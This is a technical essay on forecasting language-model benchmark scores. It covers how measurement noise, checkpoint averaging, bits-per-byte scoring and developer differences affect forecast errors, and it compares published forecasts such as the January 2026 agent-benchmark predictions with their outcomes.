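### Forecasting without a fixed curve

If no single formula fits every benchmark, a forecaster can try to learn the shapes of score curves from past training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a run's scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts five percentiles of a later score, from the 10th to the 90th.

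This is an easier problem than the ladder's. The network is given the first 20% of the target's own training and forecasts the other 80%, so its input already contains some information about whether that run is scoring unusually well by chance. The network's mean absolute error was 1.99 points. The usual S-shaped curve from loss to score, fitted separately for each task, had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the model's actual later loss instead of a forecast.

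Both methods predicted the same target scores, so comparing them limits how much of the S-shaped curve's error could be noise. Over thousands of forecasts, unpredictable noise would add to every method's error. It can therefore account for at most about 2 of the curve's 3.56 points of error, and probably less, since the network's predictions are also imperfect. The rest comes from either the curve fitting poorly or chance variation that was already visible in the first fifth of the run.

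The limit on noise is much tighter on some benchmarks than on others. On HellaSwag, the network's error was 0.5 points and the S-shaped curve's was 4.0, so almost none of the curve's error was unpredictable noise. On BoolQ, the network's error was 5.3 points and the curve's was 6.5, while predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 7.0. BoolQ scores may be mostly noise at these model sizes, or they may follow a pattern that none of the methods has found.

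Hu and colleagues also tested models unlike those in the training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large on these as on new seeds of familiar models. Noise could explain this only if larger models were far noisier than smaller ones. More likely, the relation between loss and score differs between model families, so a curve fitted to one family is wrong for another.

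The network's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of results, and it contained 77.6%. The range from a version given only past scores, without token probabilities, contained 74.6%. Both sets of intervals were slightly too narrow, but close enough to be useful. If the errors followed a bell curve, an average error of 2 points would correspond to an 80% interval of roughly 3 points either way. However, a developer has to complete a fifth of the training run before making these forecasts, whereas the ladder of Bhagia and colleagues used about 3% as much compute as its smaller target.

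## Does less noise lead to smaller forecast errors?

If noise causes much of the forecast error, noisy benchmarks should be harder to forecast, and removing noise should make forecasts more accurate. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues tested both predictions on 30 benchmarks. Their forecasts use the ladder and the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues, and mainly target a 13-billion-parameter model.

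### Signal, noise and their ratio

They measure noise within a single training run. If m₁ to mₙ are the scores of the last n checkpoints and m̄ is their average, then

noise = √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

This is the standard deviation as a share of the score. Signal is how far apart a benchmark places different models trained with similar compute:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

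A developer comparing models would first want to know the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the gap between the best and worst models with one model's typical fluctuation between checkpoints. Among models with about as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter one, TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions) had a signal of 14.1% and noise of 0.2%, a ratio of 60. On BoolQ the ratio was 1.2, so the gap was barely larger than the fluctuation.

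Heineman and colleagues first used the ratio to study a simpler kind of prediction. They took models trained on 25 datasets and checked how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as 1-billion-parameter models did. Benchmarks with a higher ratio gave more reliable rankings (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted this reliability well. They chose this definition of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the strongest correlation, which could have exaggerated the result. However, the second-best definition, the relative standard deviation of the models' scores, gave a correlation almost as strong.

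Signal doesn't directly affect the error of a score forecast, because that error doesn't depend on how other models score. Signal does affect how useful the forecast is. An error of 1% matters little on TriviaQA, but on BoolQ it is more than half the gap between the best and worst models.

### Late checkpoints as a substitute for seeds

Measuring training noise by retraining a 13-billion-parameter model many times would take too much compute, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether they could use the spread in scores between late checkpoints instead. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders, and compared the spread between runs on each benchmark with the spread between late checkpoints. R², the share of the variation in one spread that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for, was 0.82 for starting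 parameters and 0.86 for data order.

The late checkpoints therefore show which benchmarks are noisy, but not how many points a score would move if the developer retrained the model. The spread between checkpoints and the spread between runs can be highly correlated even if one is always twice the other. The researchers also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing runs, so their measure of noise between runs leaves out most of the noise between checkpoints. The score of a single final checkpoint contains both kinds of noise. If each had a standard deviation of 1 point, that score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

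They recommend about 20 checkpoints for measuring the spread. In their test, estimates from 20 checkpoints were nearly always within 20% of the estimate from 30. But the 20 were among those 30, which makes the agreement look better than it is. With independent, normally distributed scores, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would be within 20% of the true value about 78% of the time.

### Noisier benchmarks have larger errors

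Across the 30 benchmarks, noise in the 13-billion-parameter model's late checkpoints correlated with relative forecast error at 0.65 (R² = 0.43). Noise is therefore a useful warning sign of large errors, but it explains less than half of the variation in them.

The correlation also doesn't prove that noise causes the errors. Heineman and colleagues divide both the noise and the forecast error by the score, which makes both larger on benchmarks where the model scores low. These are often hard benchmarks where small models score near zero, and they would be difficult to forecast even without noise.

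Their detailed results allow a more direct comparison. The table shows relative errors for some of the benchmarks. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with stricter tests.

| Benchmark | Forecast error | Noise in the target | Error divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.9% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 2.9% | 0.2% | 12 |
| MMLU | 3.3% | 0.6% | 6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 13.0% | 1.4% | 9 |
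| GSM8K | 20.6% | 3.7% | 6 |

If the target's noise were the only source of error, about 95% of errors would be less than twice the noise. Only five of the 29 benchmarks with figures for both noise and error have errors that small, and the median error is about six times the noise. The errors are this large even though the researchers averaged the target's late checkpoints, which should have removed much of this noise from its score. If noise explains many of these errors, it must have come from the small models' scores, since the fitted curve can magnify noise in those scores.

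TriviaQA and HumanEval+ have similar forecast errors, but the TriviaQA error is far too large to be a fluctuation between the target's checkpoints, while the HumanEval+ error could easily be one. When two benchmarks have similar errors, Heineman and colleagues prefer the one with less noise, because its error is better evidence of how well the curve predicts.

### Can an error be smaller than the noise?

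Heineman and colleagues conjecture that noise in the target sets a lower bound on the true forecast error, and that any forecast with a smaller error was lucky. The conjecture is right about long-run averages but can mislead when applied to a single forecast.

If the noise in the target score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a perfect curve will miss the score by less than σ 68% of the time, so a good forecast usually has an error smaller than σ. Exactly how close it gets is luck, because nobody can predict the random part of the score. A curve that is wrong by 2σ will also land within σ of the score by luck about 16% of the time.

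Repeated success is much harder to explain by luck. A perfect curve would come within σ of all five independent targets about 15% of the time, but a curve that is always wrong by 2σ would do so only about once in 10,000 attempts. A low average error over many targets is therefore good evidence for a forecasting method. But one model's scores on 30 benchmarks don't count as 30 independent targets.

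The bound holds for the RMSE over many targets. If a method's RMSE stayed well below σ, either the noise estimate would be too high or the forecasts must have used information about the particular runs, as those of Hu and colleagues' neural network did from the first fifth of training. Averaging the target's checkpoints also lowers the bound, because the averaged target varies less.

### Averaging checkpoints

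The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several late checkpoints from each small model, which requires more testing but no additional training. If the scores fluctuate independently from checkpoint to checkpoint, averaging five of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

Some models benefit the forecast more than others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) analyses how an error in one measured loss carries over to a forecast from a straight line on logarithmic scales. The forecast moves by the error multiplied by that model's leverage. In the notation of the earlier straight-line formula,

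leverage of model j = 1/n + (xⱼ − x̄)(x* − x̄) / Sxx

For three small models at 0, 1 and 2 powers of ten of compute and a target at 4, the leverages are −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83. If the largest model's loss is 1% too high, the forecast is about 1.8% too high, but the same error in the middle model raises the forecast by only 0.3%. Averaging five checkpoints of the largest model alone would cut the variance that noise in the three losses adds to the forecast by 56%, and doing this for all three models would cut it by 80%.

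Heineman and colleagues repeated their forecasts after averaging the last five checkpoints of each small model. They averaged the target's checkpoints both times, so only the noise in the fitted models changed. Errors are in points.

| Forecast | Error, final checkpoints | Error, averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Average of the maths benchmarks | 11.33 | 2.30 |
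| GSM8K | 7.46 | 3.85 |
| BoolQ | 4.13 | 2.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.44 | 8.43 |
| HumanEval | 7.71 | 8.85 |
| GSM-Symbolic P1 (harder variants of school maths problems) | 27.15 | 83.62 |

The error for all 30 benchmarks is the error in forecasting their average score. It is small partly because forecasts that are too high on some benchmarks offset those that are too low on others. On individual benchmarks, the median error fell from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but the mean error rose from 9.2 to 10.1, entirely because of GSM-Symbolic P1.

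Averaging reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. If averaging made no difference and the benchmarks were independent, at least 20 would still improve about 5% of the time, so the count is only modest evidence. The maths average improved more strikingly. Its error fell to 2.3 points, whereas dividing the original error by √5 would leave 5.1. Small models score so low on maths that tiny changes can alter the whole curve, as van Adrichem and colleagues found when they averaged seeds. Because this is only one target, some of the gain may also be luck.

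If averaging checkpoints reduces an error, the error was probably due in part to noise carried over from the small models. An error that stays the same comes from curve misfit or from noise that averaging can't remove, such as differences between seeds, since all checkpoints of a run share its seed. On ARC-Challenge, the remaining error is about ten times the training noise that Madaan and colleagues measured, so curve misfit is the likelier explanation.

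The published errors imply that the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 15% on GSM-Symbolic P1, and that averaging moved the forecast from 42% to 99%. Noise in the small models' scores therefore had a large effect on the forecast, even though removing some of it increased the error. The original noise may have happened to offset the error from a badly fitting curve.

A single checkpoint can also mislead in comparisons between training recipes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports that training first on an artificial language raised a 500-million-parameter model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test, by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but lowered it by an average of 0.28 points over six checkpoints. When scores were averaged across several other tasks, the effect always had the same direction at the single checkpoint as in the six-checkpoint average.

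Developers can also average the models' parameters instead of their scores. *MaP* (2025) argues statistically that merging N late checkpoints into one model divides the variance of the parameter noise by N, if the checkpoints' parameters vary independently around a common trend. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes combining the answers of separate checkpoints, which requires running every checkpoint and works only for tasks with a fixed set of options. Both methods create a new system, whose scores may be higher as well as steadier than those of the individual checkpoints. A forecast fitted to merged models should therefore predict the score of a merged model.

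### Dropping noisy subtasks

Many benchmarks are collections of smaller tests, and some of these are noisier than others. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a new test one at a time, starting with the highest. With 16 of the 57 subjects, the new test had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and was 2.6 percentage points more reliable at ranking training datasets. The gain was 5 points with six subtasks of AutoBencher, a benchmark of about 30,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles.

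The evidence is less direct for forecasts of scores. The 13-billion-parameter model's score was less noisy on the smaller tests, but the researchers did not measure the change in forecast error. A forecaster who uses smaller tests should choose the subtasks using one set of models and test the forecast on another.

A low ratio might be a sign of faulty questions, but the link is weak. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, and chance alone would put about seven there.

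Adding questions doesn't always solve the noise problem either. A random set of 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than all of AutoBencher. More questions average out independent errors, but they can't remove fluctuations that affect many answers at once.

Choosing individual questions also has limits. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines methods that shrink a benchmark to as few as 10 questions. None could consistently rank two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 questions, at which point random selection did about as well. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports better results from choosing questions for each model based on its estimated ability. This reduced the variation between training steps, and the researchers checked separately that the results still ranked models correctly.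 That check is essential because a test that always gave 50% would have no noise but couldn't rank models.

The main drawback of filtering is that it changes what the benchmark measures. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, the developers dropped BoolQ because models tended to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They also removed CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, from their average because it was too noisy, although they considered it a measure of a "relevant and unique capability". The remaining average is easier to forecast but reflects that skill less. They decided to report CRUXEval separately, which is better than discarding it.

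### Scoring in bits-per-byte

The third remedy is to forecast bits-per-byte on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Heineman and colleagues compared the two using curves fitted to models of roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, so these errors differ somewhat from the earlier ones. The errors are relative, and the usual score is accuracy or a similar measure of right answers. MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and SQuAD is a reading test.

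| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits-per-byte | Error, usual score | Error, bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

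The forecast error fell on 73% of the benchmarks and rose on the rest. It fell most on maths and programming, where small models get almost nothing right. On BoolQ, the error grew even though the signal-to-noise ratio became 43 times as high. Scores can be nearly free of noise and still follow a curve that the formula doesn't fit.

The relative errors also overstate the advantage of bits-per-byte, because a small change in it can mean a large change in accuracy. If the ARC-Challenge curve were as steep as the middle of Bhagia and colleagues' HellaSwag curve, the 2.1% error in bits-per-byte would correspond to nearly 4 points of accuracy. The 9.7% error in accuracy is about 6 points, so the improvement would be far smaller than the fivefold drop in the table.

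Converting the forecast into a score brings back the original problem when the small models score near zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the Delphi models' GSM8K scores in two steps, first predicting bits-per-byte and then converting it into a score. When they fitted both steps to small models alone, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and was off by 16 to 24 points.

Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the curve from bits-per-byte to accuracy. According to Marin, the Delphi team makes its own forecasts this way. But the largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of that curve, so small errors in forecast bits-per-byte still caused large errors in predicted accuracy. A developer training the most capable model yet would also have no stronger models to add.

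A good fit between the intermediate measure and accuracy doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Krajewski and colleagues tested several such measures, and each tracked accuracy with an R² above 0.95. Their two-step forecasts were still less accurate than their direct ones.

Bits-per-byte on the correct answers also doesn't measure how much probability the model gives the wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* therefore includes measures of how confident a model is in wrong answers. It also notes that in machine translation, a model's general loss can keep falling while its translations get worse.

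These problems matter less to a developer who is only choosing between two training datasets, because that comparison doesn't require converting to accuracy. *Olmo 3* used bits-per-byte this way for experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and ordinary scores for larger models.

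## Do errors exceed the noise when later models are predicted from earlier ones?

Observers can't hold the training recipe fixed as a developer can, so we should expect larger errors when they predict next year's models. Pimpale and colleagues ran the main backtest of this kind and also published forecasts for January 2026, which can now be compared with the results.

### Six routes to a score

The study tested six methods on 38 open models released between early 2023 and late 2024, using the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard: IFEval (following instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH), GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro.

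Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve straight from release date or training compute to the score. The other four go through an index of general ability, either PC-1 or Elo, in two steps:

index = c × date + d

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(g × index + h)))

Training compute can replace the date in the first step. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line only to frontier models because they wanted to forecast the frontier. They fitted the curve to all the models because they assumed that a given index corresponds to the same score whether or not a model is at the frontier.

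The backtest used the expanding window described earlier, with four blocks of models and three rounds of forecasting. The table gives each method's average RMSE, in points, on frontier models.

| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These errors rest on very few results. In the published table of scores, only about 16 scores in the three test blocks beat every earlier score on the same benchmark, and they came from eight models. Each benchmark had between zero and two of these new records per block. If the eight models count as eight independent errors, the RMSE has a relative uncertainty of 25%, so the 8.2 could easily have been 6 or 10. The backtest therefore doesn't establish that PC-1 is a better intermediate step than Elo when forecasting from dates. The compute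 and date methods also probably weren't scored on exactly the same models, since a model can be at the frontier for its date but not for its compute.

Scoring only new records also leaves out forecast errors made when scores stop improving. No model in the table that was released after January 2024 beat the 51% that a DeepSeek model had scored on MuSR. A method that predicted steady progress on MuSR would have been wrong, but the backtest ignored any block without a frontier model, so it would not have counted the error.

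Pimpale and colleagues didn't include a no-change forecast, but one can be calculated from their table. Repeating the best score from the earlier blocks gives an RMSE of about 7 to 11 points on the same records, depending on how the errors are averaged. The low end comes from calculating an RMSE for each benchmark in each round and averaging those, which seems to be how the paper calculated its own figures. The best of the six methods may therefore have been no more accurate over windows of a few months than assuming no progress.

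### Comparing the error with the noise

A benchmark would need only 37 questions for question sampling alone to produce an error of 8.2 points at a score of 50%, and the smallest of these six has about 500. The standard errors below use approximate question counts and the best score among the 38 models.

| Benchmark | Questions (approximate) | Best score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 540 | 87% | 1.4 points |
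| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,800 | 73% | 0.6 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1,300 | 38% | 1.3 points |
| GPQA | 500 | 38% | 2.2 points |
| MuSR | 750 | 51% | 1.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 56% | 0.5 points |

The root mean square of these standard errors is 1.4 points. Since squared errors add, sampling noise of that size would account for about 3% of the best method's squared error. Even 3% overstates the share, because the methods forecast scores on the published questions, and every model answered the same ones.

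The table leaves out training noise. Adding 2 points for it, the upper end of the range that seemed reasonable for an established skill, would raise total noise to 2.5 points and its share to 9%. The remaining error would still be 7.8 points.

Noise carried over from the fitted models is harder to rule out. In the first round, only four models had set a new Elo record. For a line fitted to four models with those release dates, the straight-line formula gives a February 2024 forecast error with a standard deviation of about 1.7 times the noise in a single model. With 2.5 points of noise per model, that would be about 4 points, enough to account for a quarter of the squared error. The share should be smaller in later rounds because they had more data.

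The comparison also leaves out setup differences. The leaderboard tested every model in the same way, which removes differences between testers, but the same setup can still suit some models better than others. On MATH Level 5, Qwen2-72B scored 38% and its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%. According to Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, the benchmark only gave marks for answers that exactly matched the expected one. The newer model probably wrote its answers in a form that the grader didn't accept. The backtest ignored its score because it wasn't a record, but similar scores in earlier blocks distorted the fitted curve. For instance, Qwen1.5-110B scored 0% on the same test, while a model with almost the same Elo scored 25%.

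### Which step goes wrong

Retracing one forecast from the published table shows where an error can come from. Six of the 29 earliest models set a new Elo record, from Vicuna 7B in March 2023 (1,005) to Llama 3 70B in April 2024 (1,206). A least-squares line through these six rises by 153 Elo points a year and predicts 1,253 for September 2024. Qwen2.5-72B came out that month with an Elo of 1,259, so the first step of the forecast, which predicts Elo from the release date, was only 6 points too low.

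The second step is a curve from Elo to MMLU-Pro, fitted to all 29 models. At an Elo of 1,253 it gives a score of about 65%, which is 9 points above Qwen2.5-72B's actual score of 56%. That error is about 20 times the benchmark's standard error. Using the model's actual Elo raises the forecast to 66%, so all of the error comes from converting ability into a score.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the second step separately by giving the curve each later model's actual index. The RMSE was 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo. These figures cover all later models, not just frontier models, so we can't subtract them from the errors of the full methods. But they suggest that a forecaster who knew next year's Elo ratings would still make large errors.

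Part of the problem is that the curve runs from 0 to 100% on every benchmark. Hugging Face lists four answer choices for GPQA, and two, five and three for the parts of MuSR, so guessing gives about 25% on GPQA and 34% on MuSR. The 38 models scored between 33% and 51% on MuSR. Guessing could account for most of each score, but a curve that starts at 0% attributes it to ability.

### The forecast for January 2026

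In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions) and RE-Bench (seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research). They predicted Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. They chose Elo over PC-1, although PC-1 had done slightly better in the backtest, because nearly all public frontier models have Elo ratings and many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires.

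They made separate forecasts for weak and strong scaffolds. For the weak one, they tested 17 models with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For the strong one, they added the best results on public leaderboards. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their weak scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

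| Benchmark and scaffold | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, strong | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points | 1.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, weak | 54% | 76.8% | −22.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Cybench, strong | 66% | 82% | −16 points | 6.2 points |
| RE-Bench, weak | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 | unknown |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the start of 2025 and the best by the end of it. The results are the end-of-year scores, apart from the weak-scaffold score. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, 47 on Cybench and 0.52 on RE-Bench. The actual forecasts were closer on all three, so fitting a trend was much more useful over a year than over the backtest's short windows.

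**SWE-bench Verified, strong scaffold.** The 80.9% is Anthropic's average over five runs of Claude Opus 4.5. Single runs of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, so an average of five should vary by less than 1 point. Combined with 2 points of training noise, the total is about 2.2 points, and the forecast missed by nearly three times that. Noise also tends to raise record scores, because a record is the highest of several noisy results. If five equally good models each have 2 points of noise, the best score will on average be 2.3 points above that model's true level. Noise in the target is therefore even less likely to explain a forecast that was too high.

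The size of the miss depends on which numbers are compared. The paper's introduction gives the forecast as 85%, which would reduce the miss to 4 points. Testers also use different versions of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 mini the difference was only 0.1. The scaffold matters more. Scores rose significantly after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits in February 2026.

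**SWE-bench Verified, weak scaffold.** No one seems to have repeated the test with the original simple scaffold. The nearest substitute is the benchmark's own leaderboard, which runs every model with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that provides only a command line. Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%. The forecast was 23 points, or 12 standard errors, too low.

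Differences in setup probably explain some of this gap. The leaderboard ran both models with a high level of reasoning, whereas the forecast assumed no extra computation at test time. The limit of 50 messages may also have held the older models back. Scores from the first and second major versions of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable either, according to SWE-bench.

It's still hard to explain the whole gap this way. The forecasts put the strong scaffold 33 points ahead of the weak one, but the actual scores were 4 points apart. Newer models seem to need much less help from a scaffold, and a curve fitted to older models couldn't have predicted that. The same forecast predicted that models would first reach 90% with a weak scaffold in January 2028. By September 2026, at least 16 months earlier, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. Some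 of that score may come from memorised solutions, which OpenAI's audit found in every frontier model it tested.

Anthropic ran 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% on average. With so few tasks, the standard error is 6.2 points, so the 16-point miss is 2.6 standard errors. It is the second-largest miss in the table in points, but it is weaker evidence of a bad curve than the much smaller miss on SWE-bench Verified, which is larger relative to sampling noise.

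The scores used to fit the curve were noisy too. The best model in the simple scaffold had solved 8 of the 40 tasks (20%). If it had solved 6 and the whole curve had shifted to match, the forecast would have fallen from 66% to 58%. With 10 solved, it would have risen to 72%. Noise in a few tasks' results could therefore explain a good part of the miss, though probably not all of it.

**RE-Bench.** The code that the model starts with counts as 0 and a human expert's result as 1, so a model can score above 1. The forecast was 0.73, and Epoch AI gives 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, though that result covers only five of the seven tasks. Even if the model had not improved the starting code on the other two, its average over all seven would be 0.81, which is still above the forecast.

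The usual formula for the standard error doesn't apply here, because the tasks aren't marked simply right or wrong. An average over five tasks is imprecise when the highest possible score ranges from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also reports an especially large improvement over earlier Gemini models on two of the tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast for this benchmark to be uncertain. Their 95% interval for when a model would reach a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which includes the actual date but also almost any other plausible date.

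In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, some of the researchers said they thought the forecasts were too low because nearly all the fitted models came from before developers began training models to reason at length. The forecasts were too low for Cybench, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified with the weak scaffold. But the forecast for SWE-bench Verified with the strong scaffold was too high, so raising every forecast would have made that one worse.

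### A boundary for the top 2%

Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the score that separates the top 2% of models at a given training compute, using thousands of models from the same leaderboard and its predecessor. They fitted the floor and ceiling of their S-shaped curve to the data, whereas Pimpale and colleagues fixed them at 0 and 100%. The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so only about 2% of models end up above the curve.

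The backtest had four periods, one covering everything up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters, which allowed three tests. The coverage error stayed within 2% on four benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR).

A coverage error is a share of models, so it doesn't measure how many points the boundary is off by. Suppose that 1,000 later models fall in the tested range and 20 of them should score above the boundary. If 40 do, the coverage error is −2%, whether those models beat the boundary by half a point or by 20 points. To convert this error to points, we need to know how widely scores vary among models with the same compute. If those scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a coverage error of −2% means that the boundary is 3 points too low. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it is less than 1 point too low.

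The measure is nearly useless for detecting a boundary that is too high. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error can't exceed +2%, and a boundary 30 points too high would still count as "within 2%". Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the fitting penalty on later models, which does grow in this case. The penalty was 21% higher than on the models used for the fit, but 21% lower than for a boundary set at one constant score. It was stable from one period to the next on the four benchmarks above.

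Measurement noise affects this test less than it affects a forecast for one model. Noise lifts some models into the top 2%, which raises the boundary slightly, but this happens in both periods and mostly cancels. The share of models above the boundary also has sampling noise. Its standard error is 0.4 percentage points for 1,000 independent models. But many leaderboard models are variants of one another, and if they carry only as much information as 100 independent models, the standard error is 1.4 points and a shift of 2 points could be chance.

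The test also leaves out the hardest part of forecasting the frontier, because it covers only the range of compute that both periods share. If the largest model in one period used 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest in the next used 10²⁵, Zhang and colleagues would have dropped the larger one, although next year's best models are likely to be in that higher range. The test therefore measures only drift, the change over time in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Pimpale and colleagues' date-based forecasts include both drift and growth in compute but can't separate them.

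The drift on hard maths was already clear in the first test, where too many later models scored above the MATH Level 5 boundary. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree. In a second analysis by Zhang and colleagues, based on model size and date, the fitted maths boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%.

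Part of that rise comes from more compute rather than better methods, because developers can train a small model on far more text. When Zhang and colleagues compared newer models at equal compute, the maths boundary had risen mainly among the models with the most compute. Still, the standard error on this benchmark is only about 1 point, so noise could not plausibly produce a shift this large.

### What repeated measurement can't remove

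Much of the remaining error comes from differences between developers. Three models in Pimpale and colleagues' table have almost the same Elo:

| Model | Elo | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,102 | 74% | 32% |
| Phi-3-small | 1,102 | 65% | 45% |
| DBRX | 1,103 | 54% | 37% |

Any forecast based on Elo must give all three models the same score on each benchmark. The best single guess for IFEval, 64%, would miss two of them by 10 points. Llama 3.2 3B is the best of the three at following instructions and the worst at MMLU-Pro, so adjusting the curve can't fix the errors on both benchmarks. Testing the models again wouldn't help, because these gaps are many times the standard errors. A larger collection of models would give a better estimate of how much developers differ, and so a better calibrated interval. But the interval wouldn't become much narrower unless the forecaster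 knew who would build the next frontier model and how.

Changes in training methods are harder to allow for, because they shift many models in the same direction at once. The maths boundary and the shrinking advantage of strong scaffolds are both examples. A forecaster can check how large past shifts were, but the backtest's 38 models cover less than two years and end just as reasoning models were arriving.

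Benchmark ceilings add a third source of error, and it isn't always clear where the ceiling is. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, while OpenAI's audit implied about 16%. By the end of 2025, 87% of the tasks had each been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's runs, the same figure as the strong-scaffold forecast. A forecaster who set the ceiling at 87% would have predicted a lower and probably more accurate score for January 2026, but would then have been wrong by 10 points in September.

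Removing all sampling noise from the backtest scores would have reduced the best method's error only from 8.2 points to about 8.1.

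## How did forecasts published before the models existed turn out?

Publishing a forecast before the models exist prevents most of the leaks that can make a backtest look too accurate, but which score counts as the result can still matter as much as the forecast.

Measurements changed for several benchmarks in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI reviewed. The survey gave a starting score of about 24% for FrontierMath, which OpenAI had measured for its model o3, but the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, where o3 scored closer to 18.7%. A July update altered most of the 361 computer tasks in OSWorld, such as adding page numbers to a document, and 10% of the tasks rely on live web data. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which doubled the forecasters' error.

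### Formulas fixed in May 2024

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published their fitted formulas in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* in May 2024 and promised to check them against new models four months later. They collected the scores of 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks and reduced each model's scores to three weighted sums, which kept about 97% of the variation between models. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert those sums into a score on another task. They fitted most curves only to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the amount used to train Llama-2 7B.

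Each formula can also be written in terms of the original benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unscrambling words, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 MMLU + 3.02 ARC-Challenge + 5.73 HellaSwag + 2.44 Winogrande − 1.06 TruthfulQA + 1.21 GSM8K + 2.48 XWinograd − 0.08 HumanEval − 12.28

where p is the forecast score. They fixed the weights in advance, but the inputs are the new model's own benchmark scores, so the formula predicts one score from others and not how capable models will be by a given date.

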